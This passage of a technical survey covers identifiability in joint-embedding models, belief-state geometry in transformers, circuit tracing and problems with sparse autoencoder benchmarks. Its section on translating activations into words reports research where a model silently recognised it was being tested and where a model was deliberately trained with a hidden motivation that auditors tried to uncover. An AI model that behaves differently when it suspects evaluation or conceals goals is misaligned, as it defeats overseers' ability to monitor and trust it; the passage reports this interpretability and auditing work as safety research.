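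The policy's data broke several assumptions. The angles were not Gaussian, the shoulder could turn past a half-circle and wrap around, and the wrist moved faster than the shoulder. Unequal speeds matter because a nonlinear function of a slow factor can be more predictable than a fast factor. For example, if two Gaussian factors have correlations over time of 0.99 and 0.9, the square of the slow factor has a correlation of 0.98, so it can displace the fast factor in the embedding. With frames one step apart, the probe scored 0.71 for the shoulder and about zero for the wrist.

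In a separate simulation that varied only the shape of the factors' distribution, recovery was best for the bell curve, as the theorem predicts. This complicates training on a robot's own behaviour, since a policy that pursues goals does not visit states at random. Klindt and colleagues suggest collecting data through exploration that resembles a random walk.

### Natural photographs

The true factors behind natural photographs are unknown, so the researchers instead used ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet pictures for properties such as unusual pose or background. They trained linear probes on 64 numbers from each encoder and report balanced accuracy (guessing scores 0.5), averaged over the nine properties with more than 1,000 balanced examples.

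| Encoder | Average of nine | Class | Pose | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA | 0.677 | 0.865 | 0.605 | 0.594 |
| iBOT | 0.628 | 0.741 | 0.583 | 0.570 |
| DINO | 0.589 | 0.666 | 0.559 | 0.559 |
| DINOv2 (far more training data) | 0.656 | 0.856 | 0.598 | 0.576 |
| DINOv3 (far more training data) | 0.645 | 0.813 | 0.589 | 0.578 |
| Untrained network | 0.545 | 0.620 | 0.530 | 0.532 |
| Raw pixels | 0.533 | 0.585 | 0.516 | 0.517 |

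DINO and iBOT are other encoders that learn without labels, trained here on the same pictures and schedule as LeJEPA. LeJEPA scored highest on eight of the nine properties. However, its training objective had shaped the 64 numbers used in the test, while the other encoders' 768 numbers had to be compressed to 64, which may have discarded useful information. A score of 0.6 for pose or background is only slightly better than guessing. Noise in the human labels limits the possible scores, but these results are far below the near-perfect recovery in simulation.

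### Angles and directions

A Gaussian describes an angle poorly, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are only 2 degrees apart. In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) extend the theorem to factors that lie on curved surfaces. Their main condition is that the surface's coordinates are the slowest-changing functions of the state, with no nonlinear function equally slow. Uniform distributions on a sphere and on a suitable torus (the surface formed by two independent angles) satisfy this condition. If training pushes the embeddings towards the same distribution on the same surface, every optimal embedding is again a rotation or reflection of the true state. The Gaussian is unique only among the flat, additive-noise worlds that Klindt and colleagues considered.

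The researchers tested every combination of three worlds and three target distributions. The numbers are R² for reading the true state from the embedding:

| True state | Gaussian target (2 numbers) | Sphere target (3 numbers) | Torus target (4 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on a plane (2 numbers) | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Viewing direction (3 numbers) | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Two joint angles (4 numbers) | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

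The matching target scored best in every row, but the table exaggerates the effect of geometry. A linear regression on two numbers can explain at most two thirds of the variance in three equally variable, uncorrelated coordinates, and at most half of the variance in four. With three numbers and four coordinates, the limit is three quarters. The scores of 0.669, 0.493 and 0.737 are close to these limits.

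A further test used a Gaussian target with as many coordinates as the true state, which lay on a product of two 64-dimensional spheres. R² was 0.967 with the matching target and 0.795 with the Gaussian one, so geometry matters even when the target has enough coordinates.

The 0.996 for joint angles is the average of five successful runs out of ten. The other five averaged about 0.60, possibly because they captured only one of the two angles. Their training loss was higher, so a user could have spotted them without knowing the true angles. Choosing the target is harder because the user must know the shape of the state space in advance, and a real scene may combine positions, angles and categories.

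### Separating the individual factors

A rotation can still be a problem when someone wants to change only one thing. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one coordinate of the embedding mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup also shifts the knife.

No test of the embedding's distribution can detect the mixing, so DSReg relies on which parts of the observation each variable affects. If one factor affects pixels 1 to 3 and another affects pixels 3 to 5, there are six links between factors and pixels. After a 45-degree rotation, each new variable affects all five pixels, so there are ten links. The rotation with the fewest links therefore separates the factors.

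The method works on an encoder that has already been trained:

1. Rescale the embedding so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1.
2. Pick a set of data points and, around each one, fit a linear regression that predicts the observation from the embedding.
3. Find the rotation that makes the regression coefficients sparsest, measured by the sum of their absolute values.

Zheng and colleagues prove that minimising the number of links recovers every factor, up to order and sign. They assume that the embedding is already a rotation of the true factors, that no two factors affect exactly the same set of observed variables, and that effects do not cancel in special ways. Step 3 uses the sum of absolute values as a practical substitute for the number of links, which the proof minimises. The method trains no decoder, but its local regressions do use the observations.

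The condition on the observed variables allows one factor to affect all the variables that another affects. For example, a lamp's brightness may change every pixel while a ball's colour changes only some. The condition is still hard to meet with raw pixels. If a ball can appear anywhere in a picture, its horizontal and vertical positions can both affect every pixel, so they cannot be distinguished by counting links. The choice of observed variables therefore matters, and the method permits a fixed preprocessing step before the regressions.

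In simulations, DSReg recovered the factors almost perfectly when their sets of affected variables differed, even by a single variable. When two factors had identical sets, it isolated the pair from the other factors but could not separate the two. On rendered scenes, it did as well as a rotation fitted with the true factors as labels, while three standard methods that use only the embedding left the factors mixed. It also outperformed β-VAEs on a version of dSprites, although the encoder there had only partly achieved linear recovery. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

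A variational autoencoder with a diagonal posterior also selects a rotation. It favours variables whose effects on the picture are perpendicular, while DSReg favours variables that affect few parts of the picture. Neither bias comes from declaring the variables in advance.

Zheng and colleagues suggest looking at how factors with identical effects change over time, or intervening on them. *Do-JEPA* (2026) uses interventions in training joint-embedding world models, but does not try to recover causal variables from pixels.

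### Versions with explicit latent variables

Some researchers have turned joint-embedding predictors into latent-variable models. The version by Gögl and Yau has random variables for the two embeddings and for whatever about the second view remains uncertain given the first. Researchers can use its decoders to see the effect of changing a variable.

An experiment on artificial data with two clusters tested the role of reconstruction. When the model included reconstruction, a probe on the first view's embedding identified the cluster with over 99 per cent accuracy. Without reconstruction, accuracy fell to 57 per cent, and adding LeJEPA's penalty raised it only to 83 per cent. Reconstruction therefore made the cluster easier to identify in this model, contrary to the usual argument for leaving it out. But identifying a cluster is much easier than recovering each true factor.

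*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* adds a random variable of 128 numbers to I-JEPA without adding a decoder. During training, one network infers this variable from the visible and hidden parts of a picture, and another learns to predict it from the visible part alone. Different random draws give different predictions for the hidden part. To see these predictions, the researchers had to train a separate diffusion model that turns embeddings into pictures. The draws differed about four times as much in ambiguous regions as in predictable ones such as sky.

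The spread of the predictions also correlates weakly with their actual error, with a rank correlation of 0.33 across all patches and an average of only 0.16 within a picture. A linear probe on the larger of two models classified 78.3 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 77.5 per cent for I-JEPA. The random variable represents uncertainty about the picture, and the objective does not assign a separate factor to each of its 128 numbers.

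### Looking inside trained models

Little interpretability work has directly studied trained joint-embedding predictors so far, and much of it concerns V-JEPA, a family of video encoders. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) argues that the lack of a pixel decoder makes these models harder to inspect. If a decoder is added afterwards, a detail in the picture may come from the decoder rather than the encoder. The paper instead compresses the activations of V-JEPA 2 into discrete symbols and studies those.

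Sparse autoencoders need no decoder to pixels either. Tjitrahardja (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, trained one on V-JEPA 2's activations for first-person videos in which an object might change state, for instance by being cut. It had 16,384 features, with at most 32 active at each position, and reproduced 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. A linear classifier detected state changes with an AUROC of 0.751 using the features and 0.702 using the original activations (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the classifier had 16 times as many inputs when it used the features, and the comparison used a single split of the data.

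Tjitrahardja then examined the ten features that rose most around the moment of change, watching five clips for each. Five features had a recognisable pattern, such as a hand adjusting its grip on an object, and the other five remained unclear. The evaluation relied on probes and visual inspection, so it cannot establish whether V-JEPA 2 uses these features in its predictions.

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) adds causal tests and compares V-JEPA 2 with VideoMAE-v2, which learns by reconstructing missing pixels. In both models, the direction of motion and the difference between possible and impossible events abruptly become readable in the middle layers, then become less so towards the output. Speed and similar quantities are readable in earlier layers. Many activations together encode the direction of motion, and changing only a few dimensions does not steer it well.

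The paper concludes that these encoders have no compact, reusable representation of the physical state. This does not contradict the theorem, because V-JEPA 2 was not trained with LeJEPA's Gaussian penalty. But it does suggest that predicting embeddings instead of pixels is not enough to make a video model represent the physical state as a short list of variables.

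## Hidden variables inside autoregressive transformers

Unlike a joint-embedding predictor, an autoregressive language model cannot leave out details that are hard to predict, because its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Each clue it misses in the earlier text raises that loss. If a hidden quantity shaped the text, estimating it improves the predictions, so training can produce an internal variable that the model's designers did not specify.

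### A coin of unknown bias

Fleuret's coin example from the first section, with ε = 0.1, is equivalent to picking one of two coins at random and tossing it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. After a single head, Bayes' rule gives the probability that this is the heads-favouring coin:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

Statisticians call this probability a belief. The second toss is a head with probability 0.82. A model that ignored the first toss would keep predicting 0.5, and its average loss on the second toss would be 0.22 nats higher than if it had used the first.

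A second head raises the belief to 0.988 and the prediction to 0.890. A head and a tail, in either order, return both to 0.5. If d is the number of heads minus the number of tails, the belief is

b = 9^d / (9^d + 1)

A good predictor has to represent b or something equivalent, such as d or the prediction itself, 0.1 + 0.8b. The training objective doesn't determine which form the network stores, but the form affects how easily we can find b. A linear probe can recover b exactly from the prediction but only roughly from d, because b hardly changes once d passes 2.

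### What a perfect predictor has to keep

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, state the general condition. They call a summary s of the tokens so far predictive sufficient if it predicts the next token as well as the full sequence does:

p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(xₙ₊₁ | s(x₁, …, xₙ))

A language model computes its prediction from a final list of activations. If the predictions are perfect, those activations must form a predictive sufficient summary, since two sequences with identical final activations get identical predictions. In three kinds of data, theory identifies a natural summary:

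- For independent draws from an unknown distribution, it is a set of statistics such as the mean and variance of the draws so far.
- If a hidden state changes from token to token, it is the probability of each possible next state.
- If the data come from one of a fixed list of sources, such as the two coins, it is the probability of each source.

The researchers trained three-layer transformers on artificial data of each kind and fitted simple probes to the activations. In the hardest case, the data were points scattered over one of 784 possible rectangles. After 50 points, the probe identified the right rectangle 99.5 per cent of the time when the rectangles lay on an even grid and 88.5 per cent when the grid was uneven. After only 20 points, the figures were 87.3 and 66 per cent respectively.

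For sequences with four hidden states, the probe recovered the forecast of the next state with 90.8 per cent accuracy. One token later, it recovered that same forecast with only 66.6 per cent accuracy, which suggests that the network replaces old forecasts instead of storing them. In another test, on sequences of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, a probe of the activations at the tenth number could recover the mean and spread of all ten and the exact value of the tenth, but only noisy values for the other nine. The activations therefore held more of a summary than a copy, although a transformer has little need for a copy because it can attend to earlier tokens.

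In an extended version of their work, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) study real text and report that large language models encode the topic mixture that latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard latent-variable model of documents, infers from the same text.

The theory sets a minimum on what a network must represent, which can be less than the full belief. In a process with three hidden states and two possible tokens, the belief has two free numbers, because its three probabilities add up to 1, but the next-token distribution has only one. Different beliefs can therefore give the same next-token prediction, and a network could drop the difference between them from its final activations. That difference will matter for later tokens, but a transformer can then recompute it from the earlier context. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks keep the whole belief.

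### Belief states and their geometry

The coin becomes a hidden Markov process if someone swaps it for the other one with probability 0.1 after each toss. In such a process, a hidden state changes at random and influences each token. To update the belief, multiply it by a matrix for the token that appeared and rescale the result to add up to 1:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Here η lists the probabilities of the hidden states, entry (i, j) of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of producing token x while moving from state i to state j, and the final 1 is a column of ones. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), a head changes the probabilities for the coin used at the next toss to (0.82, 0.18). If a tail follows, the first probability falls to 0.37, but the same two tosses in reverse order give 0.63. The order of the tosses now matters, so the counts of heads and tails no longer determine these probabilities.

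With three hidden states, a belief is a point in a triangle where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each token moves the point, and the points it can reach form a pattern specific to the process. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains that this pattern might appear inside a network because the belief fixes the probability of every possible continuation, so contexts with nearby beliefs lead to similar predictions.

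Shai and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with transformers trained on Mess3, a process with three hidden states. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) summarises their finding that the final layer's activations encoded the beliefs linearly, though less strongly at some points midway through training. Mess3 alone cannot settle the question raised above because its beliefs and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a linear probe that finds one will also find the other.

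In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) used processes that make it possible to distinguish them, and ready-made language models that nobody had trained on such data. They gave six open models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov processes. They designed 30 of the processes for the study, so these were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

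The researchers fitted a linear probe to 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions in each string and tested it on the other 4,000. At the best layer, R² ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 across models and processes, but it was extremely low when they shuffled the beliefs among positions. Where beliefs in theory contain more information than next-token probabilities, the probes recovered correspondingly more. Some results were less specific, since a probe could predict the beliefs of a related process better than the mathematics of the two processes would suggest.

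To check that the models use these activations, Balcells and colleagues altered them within the subspace the probe had identified. The models still predicted about as well as the untouched model, but inserting an unrelated belief made their predictions much worse.

The models did not fully use what they had inferred. For one of the best-studied models, Qwen3.5-9B, the output was typically only as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters. Readouts trained on intermediate layers usually predicted better than the model's final output.

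Strings of letters are also far from prose. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) comes closer by having a language model write ordinary text while the researchers steer it along directions from a sparse autoencoder. A Markov chain they chose determines which directions are active, so they know the hidden variable exactly. Transformers learned the predicted belief geometry from this text. However, the planted states' ring was not the dominant geometry and was not visible in the two directions along which the activations varied most. Someone exploring the network without knowing what had been planted might therefore have missed it.

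### The board in Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is the best-known case of a hidden variable in a small autoregressive model. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. Small nonlinear probes could still recover from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The researchers then edited the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited position.

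Nanda and colleagues later found that a linear probe was enough if it labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. The variable was already encoded linearly, but the first researchers had not tried these labels.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether a trained model uses the board position when it learns a new task. They assign each possible position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on a small set of games with these labels. They examine the labels it gives to other games, and repeat this with many random labellings. If the model generalises by board position, two games that reach the same position should get the same label, and games that reach different positions should often get different ones. They score these two properties separately, with 1 as perfect and 0 as uninformative.

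They ran the test on five types of network, each trained to predict the next token. Besides Othello, they used a simpler task in which tokens move an agent left or right along a line of five positions. The table shows each score for an untrained network, followed by the score after training on next-token prediction:

| Network | Line: same state | Line: different states | Othello: same board | Othello: different boards |
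|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

On Othello, training did not make the transformer any better at treating identical boards alike, and it made the transformer more likely to confuse different boards. Yet every network's top prediction was a legal move about 90 per cent of the time.

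All the networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label if those boards allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. This fits the theory of predictive sufficiency, since predicting the next move requires only the set of legal moves. It is also compatible with the probing results, because a network can contain a readable board and use it to choose moves, while fine-tuning on a new task draws on some coarser variable.

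Every network in the table predicts from left to right, so the order of prediction cannot explain their differences. On the line task, the transformer had the lowest scores after training. The other four networks carry information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size state, whereas a transformer can access each earlier token directly. The fixed-size state may have helped, but the networks also differ in other ways.

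### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues found a starker failure in physics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to output the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fit its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. For a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities as input, the search found the correct law every time.

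Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame several design choices for this failure, starting with the tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token with a randomly initialized embedding. Neighbouring intervals therefore started out no more alike than distant ones, and the network had to learn from data which were close together. After training, the best linear readout of a coordinate from the token embeddings had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurry clusters. Without accurate coordinates, a network cannot calculate distances well, let alone a force that depends on them.

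Experiments on simple waves suggest how to improve the map. With D for the amount of training data and V for the number of tokens, the error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

Halving the number of tokens cuts the error by about 60 per cent, slightly more than the reduction from doubling the data. Another option is continuous coordinates, which need no learned map. With these, small errors build up as the model feeds its predictions back in, but Liu and colleagues reduced this buildup by adding noise to the earlier positions during training.

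With these changes, the network learned to continue orbits by fitting ellipses, as Kepler had done. To get Newton's version, the researchers limited how far back the network could look. The reason is visible in a standard approximation to the equation of motion:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) · Δt²

The planet's acceleration a(t) depends only on its current position, so two positions are enough to predict the next one. They are generally too few to determine an ellipse, so a network with a short window cannot predict by fitting one. Liu and colleagues found that such a network formed representations of the force.

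These experiments weaken the case that next-token training cannot produce a coherent model of the world. All the networks generated orbits step by step, and changing the coordinates and the window length changed what they represented. But the researchers knew which law they hoped to find and chose the window accordingly. Ellipses also correctly describe the orbits, so even in this simple world, accurate prediction did not determine which variables a network used internally.

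### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue that gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, tends to produce badly organised representations even when the outputs are excellent. They call these representations fractured, because parts of one concept are in unconnected places, and entangled, because unrelated concepts affect each other.

Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture by computing the colour of each pixel from its coordinates. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had evolved some of these networks by repeatedly choosing images they liked. The researchers trained others by gradient descent to draw the same images. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had no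 such meaning.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the problem as a gap between observation and intervention, because two representations can agree on all the data and still respond differently when someone changes them. The mixtures of position and colour in the first section also had this property. Similarly, two networks might draw identical symmetrical faces, one using a single variable for the height of both eyes and the other computing each eye's height separately. Changing one height variable would then move both eyes in the first network but only one in the second.

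The argument applies to any network trained by gradient descent, including variational autoencoders, so it is not a reason to prefer declared latent variables. It also does not show how common the problem is in language models. Training on a single picture does little to make a network separate the mouth from the rest of the skull, because the network is never trained on another skull with its mouth open. A language model is trained on the same concept in millions of contexts, which may favour reusable variables.

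The hypothesis is hard to test at scale, according to *Are UFOs Real?* (November 2026), a follow-up that looks for a remedy. It starts from the observation that the hidden activations of Picbreeder networks form simple, regular patterns. Its method learns an additional loss function that models this regularity and encourages it during training.

### Tracing circuits in production models

Without known true factors to compare against, researchers who study commercial language models look for variables with an identifiable role in a particular answer. In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced circuit tracing for this purpose. It works on one prompt at a time:

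1. Train a large dictionary of sparse features to reproduce the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers, which process the activations at each token separately.
2. Run the prompt and hold fixed the pattern of attention, which determines how information moves between tokens. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, from the prompt and from an error term for whatever the dictionary missed.
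3. Keep only the strongest contributions, which leaves a graph leading from the prompt to the answer.
4. Change some of these features in the original model and check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran through features for Texas, a word that did not appear in the prompt. Replacing those features with ones for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. The intermediate state behaved much like a latent variable, because the model inferred it from the text and changing it had the expected effect. But the researchers obtained a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

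Graphs for single prompts also do not add up to a description of the whole model. For that, researchers would have to read the weights, which apply to every input. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* why this is difficult even with perfectly clear features. A model has far more features than there are numbers in the activation vector that carries them from layer to layer, so the features' directions overlap, which creates apparent connections between unrelated features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the calculated connections joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to study such connections and scored each one by how much it affects the output and whether it helps or harms the predictions.

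In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can study a model's own neurons without a second network to untangle them. In 2023, an automated study at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons interpretable. Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, classified roughly 90 per cent of neurons as having one main job and another 7 per cent as having two related jobs, with 2 to 4 per cent unexplained.

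On this view, a neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things usually began by responding to one of them and gradually extended to the others. Cammarata describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", which no longer contains those letters. The percentages depend on how many weak activations the auditor counts and on what qualifies as one job. Human judgements of this kind also need a baseline, since Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that many methods yield plausible explanations even for randomly initialised networks. Even knowing what each neuron responds to would not explain how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

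### Translating activations into words

Two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Anthropic's team now favours research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

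Interpreting activations is urgent partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which does this much better than earlier Claude models. The output then reveals less about how the model reached its answer, so monitoring has to rely more on the activations.

Translating activations into text has proved more tractable. In the natural language autoencoders from the first section, one network describes an activation in words and a second rebuilds the activation from that description. Researchers add this bottleneck to an autoregressive model after training, and people can read it because it is written text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs that the model recognised a test on 26 per cent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with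 less than 1 per cent of real conversations. The figure was 16 per cent in an evaluation of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned a test in its output.

Anthropic also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation, which produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors who used the descriptions identified the motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without seeing the training data that had caused it. Without the descriptions, auditors succeeded in less than 3 per cent of attempts, even with other interpretability tools.

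The descriptions are sometimes false. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that did not occur in the text. Researchers can catch this kind of error by checking the original, but they have no such record of the model's reasoning. They therefore look for recurring themes instead of relying on single statements. The method also generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it describes, which makes it impractical to apply to every token of a long transcript. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis of monitors it runs in production, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

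## Can interpretability scores be compared across model families?

Bau and colleagues found that about 39 per cent of the units in one GAN layer were interpretable, while Cammarata's audit classified roughly 90 per cent of a language model's neurons as having one main function. These figures do not show that the language model is easier to interpret, because the studies used different criteria and the networks differ greatly in size and output.

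Most results from different families differ in several such ways. Tests of disentanglement mostly use small networks and artificial images, while work on language models uses ordinary text and networks with billions of weights. Papers also differ in which examples they report. Those on GANs tend to show edits that worked, whereas the researchers who traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku also reported how often their attempts failed.

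Researchers have also studied some model families more than others. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of sparse autoencoders for language, but few researchers have looked inside trained joint-embedding predictors. A more heavily studied family will have more known features, even if its features are no easier to find.

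Using the same tool on every model would remove one of these differences. Sparse autoencoders are an obvious candidate, since researchers have already applied them to language models, diffusion models and V-JEPA 2. But several recent studies show that sparse autoencoder scores are hard to interpret even within one model family.

### Untrained networks can score as well as trained ones

Researchers often score features automatically. One language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A language model then reads passages with some words marked and uses the description to judge whether the feature is active on those words. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether this score depends on the network having learned anything.

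They used Pythia, a series of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each size, they trained sparse autoencoders on the trained model and on copies with random weights, then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. As a control, they replaced the trained model's token embeddings with random noise, drawn anew each time a token appeared.

In the largest model, the scores of the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Other common measures, such as how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, were also often similar for trained and random networks.

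The sampled features suggest why. In the random networks, one feature was active on the word "tasks" and another on "small". Random layers scramble a word's embedding in much the same way each time, so a sparse autoencoder can still identify the word. A description such as "active on the word 'tasks'" then predicts almost perfectly when the feature is active.

Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that does separate the networks. If pᵢ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token i, the entropy of the feature is

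−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens is 0 if the feature is active on a single token and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks but generally stayed low in random ones. Only the trained networks had features that were spread over many tokens and still matched their descriptions.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders replied to an early version of the paper in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. They largely accepted the result but blamed the scoring method, because single-token features are the easiest to describe. They also pointed to a 2023 Anthropic test on a one-layer model with random weights, in which the researchers found many single-token features but could not make much sense of the others. The entropy results support this reply, and Heap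 and colleagues do not claim that sparse autoencoders find only what a random network contains.

The result still makes comparisons between families harder. Text is already divided into words that people can name, so a language model can get a high score from its input alone, while an image model that works on pixels can't.

### Random features in place of learned ones

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder instead. They began with artificial activations, each a sum of about 20 features from a known list of 3,200. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. All four types of sparse autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered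 features were among the most common.

For real activations, the researchers used the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the direction of each feature is random and never changes.
- **Frozen encoder:** random weights determine which inputs favour each feature, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions.
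- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.

The table gives results for one type of sparse autoencoder at layer 12 of Gemma. The probing test trains a classifier on the single most useful feature for a concept. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then give Japan as the country Paris is in, but still give French as its language.

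| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

On automated descriptions, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match the fully trained ones, but their headline comparison uses the best restricted version for each test. The frozen decoder comes close on probing and the soft-frozen decoder comes close on editing, but neither comes close on both. Across models, layers and types of autoencoder, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing.

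The editing scores also need a reference point. They average whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, or 0.5 overall. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore a weak result. At layer 19 of Gemma, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the tie there may only mean that none of the edits worked.

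The soft-frozen decoder isn't really random either. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 along a learned direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. But raising the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces the possible learned component to 0.31, lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68. Directions that stay close to their random starting points can evidently achieve much of the score on these tests. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

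### Benchmarks that reward the wrong autoencoder

The probing and editing tests belong to SAEBench, the standard collection of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of its evaluations, first measuring how much scores vary when only the evaluation's random seed changes. Scores on a version of probing that uses 113 datasets varied by about 0.2 per cent of their average. Another benchmark, Targeted Probe Perturbation, varied by 23 per cent at one of its settings.

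From this spread, Chanin calculated that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 on probing with one feature before the difference is reliable. The fully trained and frozen-decoder versions in the table above differ by 0.029. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three training runs, which reduces the noise, but a tie on a test this imprecise is weak evidence that two autoencoders are equally good.

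Two benchmarks failed more basic checks. Targeted Probe Perturbation measures whether removing the features for one category, such as a profession, leaves a classifier's other categories intact. Spurious Correlation Removal measures whether removing features can correct a planted bias in a classifier, such as treating all doctors as male. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as the sparse autoencoders trained, which would suggest that training made the autoencoders worse. On artificial activations with known features, Spurious Correlation Removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones.

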